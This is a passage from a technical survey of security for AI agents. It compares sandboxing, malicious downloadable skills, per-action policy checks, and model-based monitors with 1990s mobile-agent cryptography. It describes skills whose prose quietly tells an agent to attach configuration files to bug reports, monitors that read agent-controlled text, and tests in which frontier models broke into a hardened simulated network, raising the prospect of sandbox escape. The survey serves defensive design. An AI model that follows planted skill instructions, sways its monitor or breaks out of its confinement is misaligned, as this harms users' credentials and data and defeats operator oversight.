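The shell is the kind of command that Jansen and Karygiannis wanted safe interpreters to leave out, because it runs whatever string the agent gives it. But a coding agent would be far less useful without one. It is better to put the check beneath the shell, in the operating system, where the same restriction applies to a file write whichever tool makes it.

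Sandboxing is therefore the old defence that carries over most directly, but it cannot prevent harm within the permitted area. For example, an agent allowed to edit a code repository can also ruin it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, points out that the same prompt injection may do little in a tightly sandboxed agent but lead to data theft in one with broad access to files and stored credentials.

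### Malicious skills

Language-model agents also take in material written by strangers through skills. A skill is a folder with written instructions for the agent and often scripts. Anthropic introduced skills in Claude Code in October 2025, and users can download them from public registries. The scripts normally run on the user's machine with all the user's privileges.

For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026. They searched the scripts for suspicious patterns and used a language model to help search the instructions, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys. They then reviewed the 762 that did something suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630 of the skills collected. One was a calculator that gave an attacker control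 of the user's computer.

The true number is probably higher, because Liu and colleagues did not run the skills that matched no pattern. They also stopped each run after a minute, so a skill that waited longer could have escaped detection. More than half of the 157 came from a single actor who imitated known brands. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) confirmed 131 malicious skills, of which 82 were disguised as harmless. The most common attacks among those 82 were credential theft and malicious installers. Running skills in a sandbox without access to the user's real credentials would limit the harm from many such attacks.

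Signing skills would help with some of the rest. According to Li and colleagues, the coding agents install skills without signatures or a list of the permissions they need. A signature could expose an imitation of a known brand or a change made after publication, but it could not stop a publisher from signing a harmful skill.

Scanners have trouble detecting attacks written in prose. A script that sends a key file to an unknown address contains code that a scanner can look for. A skill could instead tell the agent to attach the configuration file to every bug report, which might be legitimate or theft depending on the skill. *SkillsMetric* (2026) tested a scanner that inspects skills without running them, using 266 malicious examples made for the study. Attacks in code triggered several of the scanner's stages, while attacks that relied on the meaning of the text produced weak signals or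 none.

Scanners may also look better than they are, because many real attacks come from a few accounts. *MalSkillBench* (2026) includes 703 malicious skills found in the wild, 81% of them from two accounts. The malware scanner VirusTotal caught 87.9% of these skills, but only 21.6% of those in the full benchmark, which consists mostly of generated examples and covers a wider range of attacks. It wrongly flagged 4 of 4,000 harmless skills.

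A skill written without malicious intent can still have too much authority. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) distinguishes whether a skill is malicious from what it could do. It cites earlier work by Nöther and colleagues, who found that most of the 473 popular skills they studied would carry out a malicious action in some configuration. A scanner that looks only for malicious intent would pass many of these skills, whereas a sandbox limits the damage whether or not the skill is malicious.

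### Checking actions instead of programs

Proof-carrying code requires the host to have the whole program before running it. With a language-model agent, a proof could cover the runtime but not the actions the model generates later. No one has a practical way to prove that a large model will never generate a request for a harmful action.

The runtime can, however, check each action before carrying it out. A policy might allow emails to colleagues and refuse all others. This check does not depend on why the model is sending an email, just as the check by Necula and Lee's host did not depend on who had written the program. The drawbacks are that the runtime must check every action and may refuse one when the task is half finished.

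Such a check can miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. An agent may be allowed to read customer records and to post on the company's website, but it should still not post the records there. CaMeL, a design that the Frontier Model Forum describes, addresses this by tracking where data came from. It turns the user's request into a program in a restricted language similar to Python, and a special interpreter runs the program and enforces the policy. This is similar to a padded cell, except that a language model writes the program.

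Some developers use a second language model to judge the agent's actions. This is more flexible than a fixed policy, but Li and colleagues found that one such monitor received text that the agent controlled. The agent, or someone who planted text in its input, might therefore be able to influence the monitor's judgment.

Proofs may still be useful when an agent writes a program to be run later. The agent could supply a proof with the code, and the host would not have to trust the model that wrote them. Language models are increasingly good at writing formal proofs, which could ease the problem that held Necula and Lee back. Someone would still have to write a policy that captured what the program should not do.

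### Agents that find new vulnerabilities

Jansen and Karygiannis note that most agent systems assumed their trusted hosts had no flaws an attacker could exploit. The Java evaluation showed that this assumption was never quite true. A language-model agent can look for new flaws in whatever confines it, whereas a mobile agent could generally use only the attacks its author had thought of.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models compromised the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2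 Astra in 12 of 12, the latter at a median cost of $168. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error made the test somewhat easier.

The result shows that these models can find a way through defences that experts had designed and reviewed. It does not show how often they could escape from a sandbox, because a company network is not one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides further evidence, reporting that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of hard challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category.

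A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. According to Constantin, AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet this threshold.

This makes the size of the reference monitor more important. Li and colleagues rate sandboxes as verifiable, meaning that someone can check the policy in advance, but the software that enforces the policy may still have flaws. A typical Linux container shares the host's operating-system kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code, too many to verify. A virtual machine gives the agent its own kernel and usually exposes less of the host's software to attack. Li and colleagues also mention seL4, a kernel small enough that its developers were able to prove it correct.

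An ordinary sandbox with few permissions is still a strong defence against most malicious skills, but operators running the most capable models should plan for it to fail. They can keep credentials and valuable data on another machine that accepts only a few kinds of request, so an agent that escapes the sandbox would still have to break into that machine to reach them.

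## Can an agent keep secrets from the machine that runs it?

The control that lets a host confine an agent also lets a malicious host read the agent's data and alter its behavior. In NIST's 1999 report, Jansen and Karygiannis observed that most defenses for hosts aimed to prevent harm, while most defenses for agents aimed only to detect it afterward. Detection does little to protect secrets, because a host can copy a key without leaving a trace.

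### Why the host can read everything

Farmer and colleagues argued in 1996 that several attractive security goals were impossible if the hosts belonged to competitors. A host has to read a program to run it, so every host on the itinerary must be able to read the agent's code, and there is little point in encrypting it. There is also little point in encrypting data that the agent needs to consult on a host its owner does not trust.

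An agent therefore cannot carry a usable key or a credit card number, because, as Farmer and colleagues put it, "Someone will peek." If the agent carried its signing key in encrypted form, it would need a second key to decrypt the first, and the host would have to hold that second key. An owner who trusted the host with that second key could use an encrypted connection to the host instead, and the agent would not need to carry a key.

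Data that the agent will not need until it gets home is easier to protect. The flight-search agent can encrypt each fare under its owner's public key so that later hosts cannot read it. But the agent cannot read the fare either, so it has to compare the offers at home.

The owner also cannot be sure that a host runs the agent correctly. The second airline could raise its competitor's fare in the agent's state, or move the program counter to the instructions that book its own flight. The owner usually cannot check the answer, because they sent the agent to find it. Sending test agents whose answers the owner can predict might catch a careless dishonest host, but a careful one would interfere only in the few cases that mattered. Inspecting the host would not work either, since its operator could tamper with the inspection program too.

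Farmer and colleagues allowed one exception in a footnote. An owner who has some assurance about the host's hardware and operating system can ensure that the host runs a valid version of a program. They also accepted that a large organisation, such as the US Department of Defense, might be able to trust all its own hosts.

### Computing with encrypted functions

In *Protecting Mobile Agents Against Malicious Hosts*, Sander and Tschudin (1998) replied that this reasoning was wrong because a host must be able to execute a program but does not have to understand what the program computes.

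Sander and Tschudin's reply built on an older idea. Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos had suggested in *On Data Banks and Privacy Homomorphisms* (1978) that a computer could work on encrypted data without decrypting it first. One of their examples was a small loan company that used a commercial time-sharing service. Sander and Tschudin encrypted the function instead of the data.

Suppose the owner's secret function is f(x) = 3x² + 5x + 2, perhaps a formula for scoring offers, and the host's input is x = 4. The owner uses additively homomorphic encryption. If E(m) stands for an encryption of m, anyone can combine E(a) and E(b) into E(a + b), and can turn E(a) into E(ka) for any whole number k they know. Neither step requires the private key. The calculation then goes as follows:

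1. The owner sends the host E(3), E(5) and E(2), and keeps the private key at home.
2. The host works out x² = 16, then turns E(3) into E(48) and E(5) into E(20).
3. The host combines E(48), E(20) and E(2) into E(70) and returns it.
4. The owner decrypts the result and gets 70.

Paillier's encryption scheme, published in 1999, is one way to do this. It encrypts m as E(m) = gᵐrⁿ mod n², where g and n are public and r is a fresh random number. Multiplying an encryption of a by an encryption of b adds the exponents of g, which gives an encryption of a + b. Raising an encryption of a to the power k gives an encryption of ka. The host in the example would therefore compute E(3)¹⁶ × E(5)⁴ × E(2) mod n².

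The host does all the arithmetic without learning the coefficients or the result. It does learn which powers of x the polynomial contains, although the owner can disguise a missing term by sending an encrypted zero. The host's input is not protected from the owner, because the owner knows f and can solve 3x² + 5x + 2 = 70, which has only one positive solution, x = 4.

Polynomials are a narrow class of functions, and an agent also needs to make comparisons and logical decisions. In 1999 Sander, Young and Yung extended the approach to logic circuits of logarithmic depth, in which the longest chain of gates grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. They needed this restriction because their encrypted output grew by a constant factor at each OR gate. If every level doubled the output, 10 levels would make it about a thousand times larger, and 100 levels would make it 2¹⁰⁰ times larger.

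In 2000 Cachin, Camenisch, Kilian and Müller removed the limit on depth, so their method could in principle handle every function computable in polynomial time. They used encrypted circuits, an idea of Andrew Yao's from the 1980s. Each wire in the circuit gets two random keys, one for 0 and one for 1. Each gate becomes a table of four encrypted entries. An evaluator who holds one key for each of the gate's two inputs can open exactly one entry, which contains the key for the correct output. The evaluator can work through the whole circuit this way without knowing which keys stand for 0 and which for 1. But the encrypted circuit is much larger than the original, so sending it uses bandwidth that mobile agents were supposed to save.

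The hidden function could also be a signing function with a private key inside it, but a host could then use it to sign anything it liked. Sander and Tschudin therefore proposed undetachable signatures, which tie the signing function to the owner's conditions. Claessens, Preneel and Vandewalle describe a later version based on the RSA signature scheme in *(How) Can Mobile Agents Do Secure Electronic Transactions on Untrusted Hosts?* (2003).

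The owner hashes a set of conditions, such as "one seat to Rome for at most $400", into a number h. The agent carries h and k = hᵈ mod n, where d is the owner's private key. The host hashes its offer into a number x and computes m = hˣ mod n and s = kˣ mod n. Since (hᵈ)ˣ = (hˣ)ᵈ, s is a valid signature on m. With the toy values n = 33, d = 7, h = 5 and x = 4, this gives k = 14, m = 31 and s = 4. Anyone can verify the signature with the public exponent, 3, by checking that s³ mod n equals m, and here 4³ mod 33 = 64 mod 33 = 31.

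The host never sees d, and every signature it can produce is tied to the owner's conditions. But it can see those conditions, so it can charge exactly $400.

### When the host learns the answer

In the polynomial example, only the owner could read the result. But many agents have to tell the host something, such as whether they accept its offer. *Cryptographic security for mobile code* (Algesheimer, Cachin, Camenisch and Karjoth, 2001) pointed out that encrypted functions alone cannot protect these agents.

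The host can keep a copy of the encrypted program and run it on as many inputs as it likes. If it could read the results of f, the inputs 0, 1 and 2 would give 2, 10 and 24, which are enough to work out all the coefficients. Similarly, suppose an agent accepts any price up to a secret limit, which is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024. The host can choose each price to halve the range of possible limits, so it can find the limit in ten runs without breaking the encryption.

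Algesheimer and colleagues argued that preventing this requires minimal trust in a third party. The third party in their design is an independent online service that helps hosts run encrypted circuits. The owner encrypts both keys for each of the host's input wires so that only the service can decrypt them. The host asks for the keys that match its input, and the service releases one key per wire. The host can then evaluate the circuit only on that input.

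The service sees only random keys, so it learns nothing about the computation. But it must not collude with the host, because together they could unlock every key and try every input. Claessens and colleagues describe the service as the software equivalent of a trusted hardware module in each host.

### Scrambled code and hidden triggers

Fritz Hohl suggested in 1998 that an agent might need to keep its secrets only for a while. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same job but is hard to understand. If a host would need a day to understand the agent, and the agent's authority expires after an hour, the host learns its secrets too late to use them. Hohl called this a time-limited blackbox. This could protect a signing key valid for an hour, but not a credit card number valid for years.

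Nobody could say how long the protection would last. Jansen and Karygiannis considered this a serious drawback, and knew of no way to establish even the minimum effort needed to reverse engineer an agent. Language models can now do much of that work, so any estimate from 1998 would probably be far too long.

A stronger kind of obfuscation would hide a program's secrets permanently. *Obfuscated Ciphertext Mixing* explains that Barak and colleagues formalised this as a transformation that preserves a program's function but reveals no more than someone could learn by choosing inputs and seeing the outputs, which is called black-box access. In 2001 they proved that no method can do this for every program.

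The counterexample, somewhat simplified, is a program that contains a password and a secret. If it receives the password, it gives a particular reply. If it receives another program, it runs that program on the password and reveals the secret if it gets the same reply. Anyone who has a copy of the program, however scrambled, can feed the copy to itself and get the secret. Someone with only black-box access has no copy to feed it and would have to guess the password.

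The proof rules out a universal method but not weaker guarantees, such as indistinguishability obfuscation, which Barak and colleagues also defined. Under this guarantee, if two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody can feasibly tell which one an obfuscated version came from. Garg and five colleagues published the first candidate construction in 2013, and in 2020 Jain, Lin and Sahai gave one that rests on well-studied assumptions. Indistinguishability obfuscation can hide a key inside some specially designed programs. But the known constructions are far too slow for an ordinary agent, and even a perfect black box would reveal the secret price limit after ten questions.

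Environmental key generation, which Riordan and Schneier proposed in 1998, hides part of an agent until the agent finds what it is looking for. Suppose an inventor wants to search a patent database without revealing the invention. The agent carries encrypted instructions and a hash of the phrase it is searching for. It hashes each phrase in the database, and when a result matches the hash it carries, it uses the phrase itself to derive the key that decrypts the instructions. Until then, a host that reads the agent sees neither the phrase nor the instructions.

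A host can still guess a predictable phrase by hashing likely candidates. Jansen and Karygiannis point out that the host could also modify the agent to print the unlocked instructions instead of executing them. Many hosts would refuse to run such an agent, because they did not let agents execute code created while they run. The host can also fake the agent's surroundings, since it supplies them.

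### Who could be the malicious host now?

A model provider has to read a language-model agent's record to run the model, so Farmer and colleagues' argument applies to the provider almost unchanged. The secrets are now mostly in the text rather than in the agent's code.

The model provider, or another company that runs the agent's runtime, may use machines owned by a cloud operator. Without special protection, the operator's administrators could read those machines' memory. They could also copy the model's weights, so a provider that keeps its weights secret has its own reason to worry about the host.

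Some developers also send their model calls through a relay, a service that gives them access to many providers through one account. The encrypted connection from the runtime ends at the relay, which opens another connection to the provider, so the relay has the whole conversation in plain text. It could keep a copy, send the request to a cheaper model, or change a tool call before the runtime carries it out.

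A developer may know much less about a relay than about a model provider or a large cloud operator. The relay is therefore the most similar of the three to the machines run by strangers that worried researchers in the 1990s.

### Encrypted inference

Fully homomorphic encryption could, in principle, let a provider run a model without reading the user's text. It allows both addition and multiplication of encrypted numbers, and Craig Gentry constructed the first such scheme in 2009. This reverses the roles in Sander and Tschudin's protocol, since the host knows the function (the model) and the user's input is secret.

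Most current systems use a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and computes on them all at once. CKKS can only add, multiply and shift the positions of these numbers, and its arithmetic is approximate, so the system must replace the model's other functions with polynomials that approximate them. Each multiplication also reduces the ciphertext's capacity for further computation. A step called bootstrapping restores that capacity, but it is slow and adds some error, as *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) explains.

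Bootstrapping and the other encrypted operations make even small models very slow. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports running Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens. Processing the prompt, before the model wrote anything, took 94.5 seconds on one NVIDIA H100, a processor widely used for AI, and 25.3 seconds on eight.

In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) measured how long a language model takes to generate text under encryption. Ordinary models cache intermediate results for earlier tokens so that they do not have to compute them again. Earlier encrypted systems could not use such a cache efficiently, but theirs can. It takes just under 100 seconds to generate each token with Llama-3-8B on a graphics processor. At 100 seconds per token, a 300-token answer would take more than eight hours. Without encryption, a model of this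 size can generate the same answer in a few seconds.

*Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) describes a system that also chooses each token under encryption, so the user can go offline until the answer is complete. With GPT-2 small, a far smaller model from 2019, the system took 544 seconds per token on H100s, down from 4,715 before optimisation. The projected bootstrapping time for Llama-3-8B, with a context of only 32 tokens, is about 26 minutes per token.

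An agent would make this worse, because its record can run to tens of thousands of tokens and it may need many turns. Faster hardware would not solve a second problem. When the model requests a tool, the request is encrypted and only the user can decrypt it. The provider cannot carry it out, so the user's machine has to take part in every turn. Algesheimer and co-authors had found the same limit on hosts, which can do the computing but cannot act on a result they cannot read.

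Yu and colleagues also assume that the server may try to learn private data but follows the protocol. A dishonest provider could run a smaller model and return that model's encrypted answer, and the encryption alone would not reveal the switch.

### Trusted hardware

The approach in Farmer and colleagues' footnote has turned out to be the most practical way around their argument. In the 1990s, researchers proposed attaching a secure coprocessor to each host, a sealed computer that the host's owner could not open or control. An agent's owner could encrypt the sensitive code so that only the coprocessor could read it. Claessens and colleagues thought this was too expensive for many applications.

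In 2000, Loureiro and Molva proposed a cheaper way to divide the work. The host would evaluate encrypted functions, and a smart card at the host would check and decrypt the results for the owner. The card needed little computing power, and a bank could give one to each customer. But smart cards were not fully secure either, since Kocher, Jaffe and Jun had shown in 1999 that attackers could recover a card's keys by measuring how much power it used.

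Manufacturers now build the protection into ordinary server processors as trusted execution environments, which isolate a running program from the rest of the system and encrypt its memory to shield it from the machine's owner. Through attestation, the environment can also prove which program it is running. The processor hashes the software and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The user's device checks the signature, compares the hash with the expected value and only then sends its data, encrypted for that environment.

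Confidential computing slows inference far less than encryption does because the processor works on decrypted data internally. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that it reduced the throughput of H100s by 4–8%, and by less with larger batches and longer inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) summarises earlier work by Zhu and colleagues, who attributed much of the overhead to moving data between the main processor and the graphics processor.

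Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same workloads with and without protection on one machine with newer B200 processors. A well-configured system lost about 1–3% of its throughput, but standard software lost 30–40% because of avoidable settings. Part of the slowdown is a fixed overhead for each operation that involves the main processor, which matters less when the system handles many requests together. The rest grows with the encrypted traffic between graphics processors. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, a company in this field, so they have an interest in reporting low figures, but Chrapek and colleagues' results are fairly close.

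The security of these environments is harder to measure than their speed, and researchers have broken them several times. In 2018 the Foreshadow attack extracted attestation keys from SGX, an earlier Intel technology. In October 2025 TEE.fail showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 could extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD servers, including attestation keys from fully updated machines. With such a key, a host can pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. The paper showed that this could also defeat the protection on NVIDIA's graphics processors.

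The TEE.fail attack requires physical access to the server, and Intel and AMD do not claim to protect against that. This limit is reasonable if the threat is a remote intruder or a curious administrator. But a malicious cloud operator has physical access, so a user of confidential computing still has to trust whoever controls access to the server.

Attestation also depends on somebody knowing what the approved software does. The hash will match even if that software stores every conversation, so the provider needs to publish the software, or let independent reviewers inspect it, before a user can learn much about privacy from the hash.

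### Keeping payment and signing at home

The simplest defence is not to give the travelling agent any valuable secrets. Jansen and Karygiannis describe a "window shopping" agent that visits sellers to look for prices. When it finds a suitable offer, a second agent, which stays on the home host or another trusted machine, completes the purchase and signs with the private key. A malicious seller can steal or destroy the window shopper, but the shopper has no authority to spend money. Sellers also take less risk with an agent that only needs to read public information.

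Farmer and colleagues had similarly expected their flight-search agent to reserve seats and the customer to pay separately while online. General Magic's imaginary traveller, Chris, instead sent out an agent with a Visa card number.

Kotzanikolaou and colleagues proposed a system with one master agent, which never travelled, and several slave agents. Each slave visited a single host, negotiated there and came back with a contract the host had signed. The master then compared the contracts. No host saw a competitor's offer, because each slave visited only one host.

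This approach gives up some of the independence that made mobile agents attractive. Jansen and Karygiannis give the example of an auction, where other bidders will not wait for an agent to get a signature from home. If the owner's device is offline, a trusted machine that is always available has to sign instead.

An owner who cannot accept the delay can limit the possible loss. Claessens and colleagues compare this to parents sending a child shopping with a little cash instead of a credit card. They also suggest splitting a signing key among several agents on different hosts. For example, a key could be split among five agents so that any three could sign together, and a thief would need to control three of the hosts.

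The same division works for language-model agents, and it is easier to arrange because the model and the runtime are already separate. The model can write a request to log in to a website, and the runtime can add the password when it sends the request. The provider then receives the password only if the user pastes it into the conversation or a tool returns it. For a purchase, the model can compare the offers and fill the basket, and a separate program on the user's device can then ask for approval and pay.

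Hiding the subject of the work from the provider is harder. A model asked to summarise a medical file has to read the file, and removing the patient's name may not hide who the patient is. The user can run an open-weight model on a trusted machine for that part of the task and send only the rest to a stronger model in the cloud. Jansen and Karygiannis similarly recommended in 1999 that an agent travel less as its task became more sensitive.

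## Can an owner detect that a host tampered with an agent's work?

In the flight search that Farmer and colleagues describe, American Airlines runs the customer's agent after United Airlines and can raise the United fare that the agent carries. United has no rival's fare to change yet, but if it suspects that American is cheaper, it can change the number of seats the customer wants from two to 100. The agent then reserves 100 seats with American, which believes its flight is full, so later customers have to book with United.

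Farmer and colleagues draw a principle from each attack. An airline's server can manipulate how an agent chooses between fares, so the agent should choose on a neutral host, such as the customer's own machine or the travel agency's. The owner should also cryptographically seal the parts of the agent's state that do not change. If the customer signs "two seats" before the agent leaves, American's server can check the signature and refuse to book 100 seats.

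The customer cannot seal the fares in advance, and encrypting each one under the customer's public key does not stop later hosts from replacing it. Since the key is public, American could delete United's encrypted fare and encrypt a higher one in its place.

### Keys that the agent destroys

In 1997 Bennet Yee proposed partial result authentication codes to give agents forward integrity, meaning a malicious host cannot undetectably change results the agent gathered before reaching it. The codes are message authentication codes, short values computed from data and a secret key. Anyone who has the key can create a code or check one, and nobody else can do either.

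The agent leaves home with a key, k₁, and the owner keeps a copy. At the first host, the agent uses k₁ to compute a code for its result. It then computes the next key, k₂ = f(k₁), and deletes k₁. The function f is one-way, like a hash, so nobody can feasibly compute k₁ from k₂. The agent repeats this at every host.

A malicious third host therefore finds k₃ in the agent. It can compute k₄ and all later keys, but not k₁ or k₂, so it cannot change either earlier host's fare and create a valid code for the new one. When the agent returns, the owner recomputes all the keys from k₁ and checks every code.

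Jansen and Karygiannis think the most serious weakness is that a malicious host can copy the key before the agent deletes it. If the first host keeps k₁, it can compute every later key. If the agent then returns to that host or reaches one of its accomplices, that host or accomplice can rewrite all the results from the first host onwards without the owner noticing.

Only the owner can check these codes, because nobody else has the keys. Yee's scheme also works with digital signatures, which any host can verify along the way. Yee also considered having a trusted service timestamp each result, but worried that this would slow the agent down, because the agent would have to stay on each host until the service's next time period began.

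### Chained signatures

Karjoth, Asokan and Gülcü (1998), in *Protecting the computation results of free-roaming agents*, proposed a family of protocols for agents that choose their own route. In the best-known version, each host signs its own offer and links it to the rest of the journey. Al-Jaljouli (2004), in *A Proposed Security Protocol for Data Gathering Mobile Agents*, restates the formulas, which in slightly different notation are:

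Oᵢ = Sigᵢ(Enc₀(oᵢ, rᵢ), hᵢ)

hᵢ = H(Oᵢ₋₁, Sᵢ₊₁)

Here oᵢ is the offer from host Sᵢ, and rᵢ is a random number. Enc₀ encrypts both under the owner's public key. Without the random number, a rival could encrypt every plausible fare and look for a match. H is a hash function, and hᵢ ties the entry to the previous entry, Oᵢ₋₁, and to the next host, Sᵢ₊₁. Sigᵢ is the host's signature on the whole entry. The owner starts the chain with a dummy offer and the hash h₀ = H(r₀, S₁), which names the first host.

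Suppose the agent visits hosts A, B, C and D. Suen (2003), in *Mobile Agent Protection with Data Encapsulation and Execution Tracing*, describes an agent that looks for a ticket from Los Angeles to Chicago, and four of the fares from that example will do here: $245 from A, $226 from B, $300 from C and $240 from D. When the agent reaches D, the chain is as follows:

| Entry | Encrypted offer | Linking hash |
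|---|---|---|
| O₀, signed by the owner | Dummy | H(r₀, A) |
| O_A, signed by A | $245 | H(O₀, B) |
| O_B, signed by B | $226 | H(O_A, C) |
| O_C, signed by C | $300 | H(O_B, D) |

D cannot read the fares, but it can see who signed them, and it has a motive to remove competing offers. It cannot change B's entry, because it cannot forge B's signature. If it deletes B's and C's entries and adds its own after A's, the owner will see that A sent the agent to B but the next offer came from D.

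With A's help, however, D can delete both:

1. D tells A to replace its entry, and sends back the agent if A has not kept a copy.
2. A signs a new entry with the same fare and the hash H(O₀, D), as if it had sent the agent straight to D.
3. D adds its own offer, linked to A's new entry, and sends the agent home.

The owner receives two offers, $245 and $240. All the signatures and hashes are correct, so the owner books with D and pays $14 more than B would have charged. If the agent visits A twice, A can tamper this way without an accomplice.

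Karjoth and colleagues claimed that their protocols gave truncation resilience, which is protection against such deletions. Blanqui (2002), in *Theory P1*, modelled the protocol in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and proved that nobody can modify any offer except the last, and that only the host whose offer becomes the last can cut the chain there. Removing B and C therefore requires only A's signature. Jansen and Karygiannis overstated the protection in 1999 when they wrote that a host could not change its entry on a second visit, or with an accomplice, without invalidating the chain.

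A and D could also extend the shortened chain, which Al-Jaljouli calls growing a "fake stem". They could send the agent to airlines known to be expensive and collect genuine signed offers that make D's fare look like a bargain.

An owner who sets the route in advance will notice that B and C are missing. The attack is a problem for agents that use what they have learned to decide where to go next, and this freedom was one of the main attractions of mobile agents.

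### Repairing the chain

In 2002 Cheng and Wei required each host to get the previous host's countersignature on its offer, and a host would countersign only once for each agent. Suppose an agent visits hosts A, B, C and D in that order. If B and D wanted to delete C's offer, B would need a second signature from A, and an honest A would refuse.

In *Analysis of a Free Roaming Agent Result-Truncation Defense Scheme*, Zhou, Onieva and Lopez showed that a loop in the agent's route defeats this repair. To keep hosts' identities private, Cheng and Wei had hosts countersign with temporary keys, and each host generated the key for the next. If an agent went from B to C and straight back to B, B could countersign its own new offer with C's temporary key, which B had generated. B could then help a later host delete everything added after B's second visit.

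Zhou and colleagues suggested either forbidding such loops or having each host generate its own temporary key. *Protecting Free Roaming Agents against Result-Truncation Attack*, by Zhou, Onieva and Lopez, develops the second option into a full protocol that defeats any two colluding hosts. Three can still succeed if two of them are neighbours on the route. Every host also has to contact its predecessor before the agent can leave, so the predecessor must be online and remember which agents it has countersigned for.

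Al-Jaljouli proposed keeping the data for the final check at home and having the agent ask each host to erase its copies before the agent moves on. A malicious host can ignore the request. Al-Jaljouli hoped a log of the agent's execution would reveal this, but a host can copy its own memory without executing any of the agent's instructions.

A simpler defence is to report the agent's route as it travels. Jansen and Karygiannis describe a scheme in which two agents record each other's movements over an authenticated channel, and one of them can stay at home. The agent at home would have a record of the visits to B and C, whatever A and D did to the chain. This requires a message at every hop, and the owner's machine, or another trusted one, has to be online to receive it.

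### Using an honest host against the owner

Roth (2001), in *On the Robustness of Some Cryptographic Protocols for Mobile Agent Protection*, found flaws in protocols by three groups, including Karjoth and colleagues. Some of these protocols relied on secure coprocessors.

Roth's interleaving attacks combine messages from different runs of a protocol. The attacker creates its own agent, gives it data from the victim's agent and sends it to an honest host, which does what the attacker cannot.

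Al-Jaljouli gives an example in which an owner wants to send a secret to one trusted host. The owner encrypts the secret under that host's public key, signs the package and puts it in an agent. An attacker intercepts the agent, strips off the owner's signature, signs the encrypted secret itself and puts it in a second agent. When the second agent arrives, the trusted host decrypts the secret and gives it to the agent, which carries it back to the attacker.

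The trusted host followed the protocol exactly. A secure coprocessor would not have helped, because it prevents key theft but still decrypts for the wrong agent if the protocol allows it.

The usual remedy is to tie all the data to one run of one agent. Cheng and Wei had the owner sign a hash of the agent's code and identity, including a different sequence number for each run. A host could then tell if an offer or a secret belonged to another agent. Roth (2002) also presented protocols meant to resist interleaving. They handled the cryptography automatically to give programmers fewer chances to make a mistake.

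### Re-running the agent

Signed offers do not show whether a host ran the agent correctly. Giovanni Vigna proposed using execution traces to check this in 1997.

The host logs every statement it executes. If a statement depends only on the agent's own variables, the log entry just identifies the statement. If it reads a value from the host, such as a fare, the host also records and signs that value. When the agent leaves, the host sends a hash of the log to the owner or a trusted third party and keeps the full log.

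If the owner becomes suspicious, they ask the host for the log and check it against the hash. A log rewritten after the complaint would not match. The owner then re-runs the agent with the recorded inputs. Suppose the agent arrives with a rival's fare of $290, the host supplies its own fare of $310, and the agent's next statement picks the cheaper one. If the host skipped that statement and went straight to the instructions that book its own flight, the re-run will follow a different path from the log. The signed log is then evidence of who cheated.

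A host can still lie about its inputs. If it falsely claims to have no seats, the trace will be consistent with that claim. Logs can also be very large. At a million statements a second and four bytes per statement, the log grows by 4 megabytes every second, 40 times the size of a 100-kilobyte agent. Jansen and Karygiannis say the method did not support agents that do several things at once, or hosts that reorganise a program to make it run faster.

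They also point out that the owner checks a trace only after noticing something suspicious. A customer who pays $240 for a ticket to Chicago may have no reason to suspect that a $226 ticket was available. Checking a random sample of journeys would help, but hosts would have to keep all their logs until the owner had chosen the sample.

### Replication and voting

An owner can also send several copies of the agent by different routes and accept the result that most of them bring back. Jansen and Karygiannis describe a version in which the task has several stages, with several hosts at each. Every host compares the copies it receives from the previous stage and passes on only those it considers valid.

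This works if most hosts are honest and the copies can do the same job in different places. Both conditions are hard to meet in the flight search. Only American has American's fares, and if the copies visit three of American's servers, the same company controls all three votes. The copies must also avoid actions that the owner wants done only once, such as reserving a seat.

In *Protecting Co-operating Mobile Agents Against Malicious Hosts*, Endsuleit and Mie (2002) designed a group of agents that work on one task together, with the group's data split into shares so that a few malicious hosts can neither read it nor change the result. More than two thirds of the hosts must be honest at any one time, because agreement is difficult to reach when some participants send different messages to different recipients.

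With seven agents on seven hosts, the group can tolerate two malicious hosts but not three. If each host has an independent 10% chance of being malicious, three or more will be malicious about 2.6% of the time. The risk accumulates as the agents move, because a corrupted agent stays corrupted. Endsuleit and Mie therefore added a way for the group to repair its members and regularly replace the shares. All this requires a lot of communication.

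Roth had earlier suggested using just two agents that check each other. Endsuleit and Mie point out that such a pair has to stop as soon as one agent is corrupted, because the corrupted agent can accuse the honest one and there is no third agent to break the tie.

### Signed records for language-model agents

The principles from the airline example are easy to apply to language-model agents. A runtime on the user's own machine is a neutral place to compare offers. It can also keep fixed details, such as the number of seats, outside the text that the model reads and writes, and check each purchase against them.

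Chained signatures are well suited to recording an agent's tool calls. An airline's server could sign each fare together with the request, the time, an identifier for the run and a hash of the previous entry. This adds little overhead, since a modern signature is 64 bytes long and takes far less than a millisecond to compute. An ordinary encrypted web connection protects the fare on its way to the runtime, but the runtime and the server share the keys that protect the data, so a saved copy cannot prove to anyone else what the server sent.

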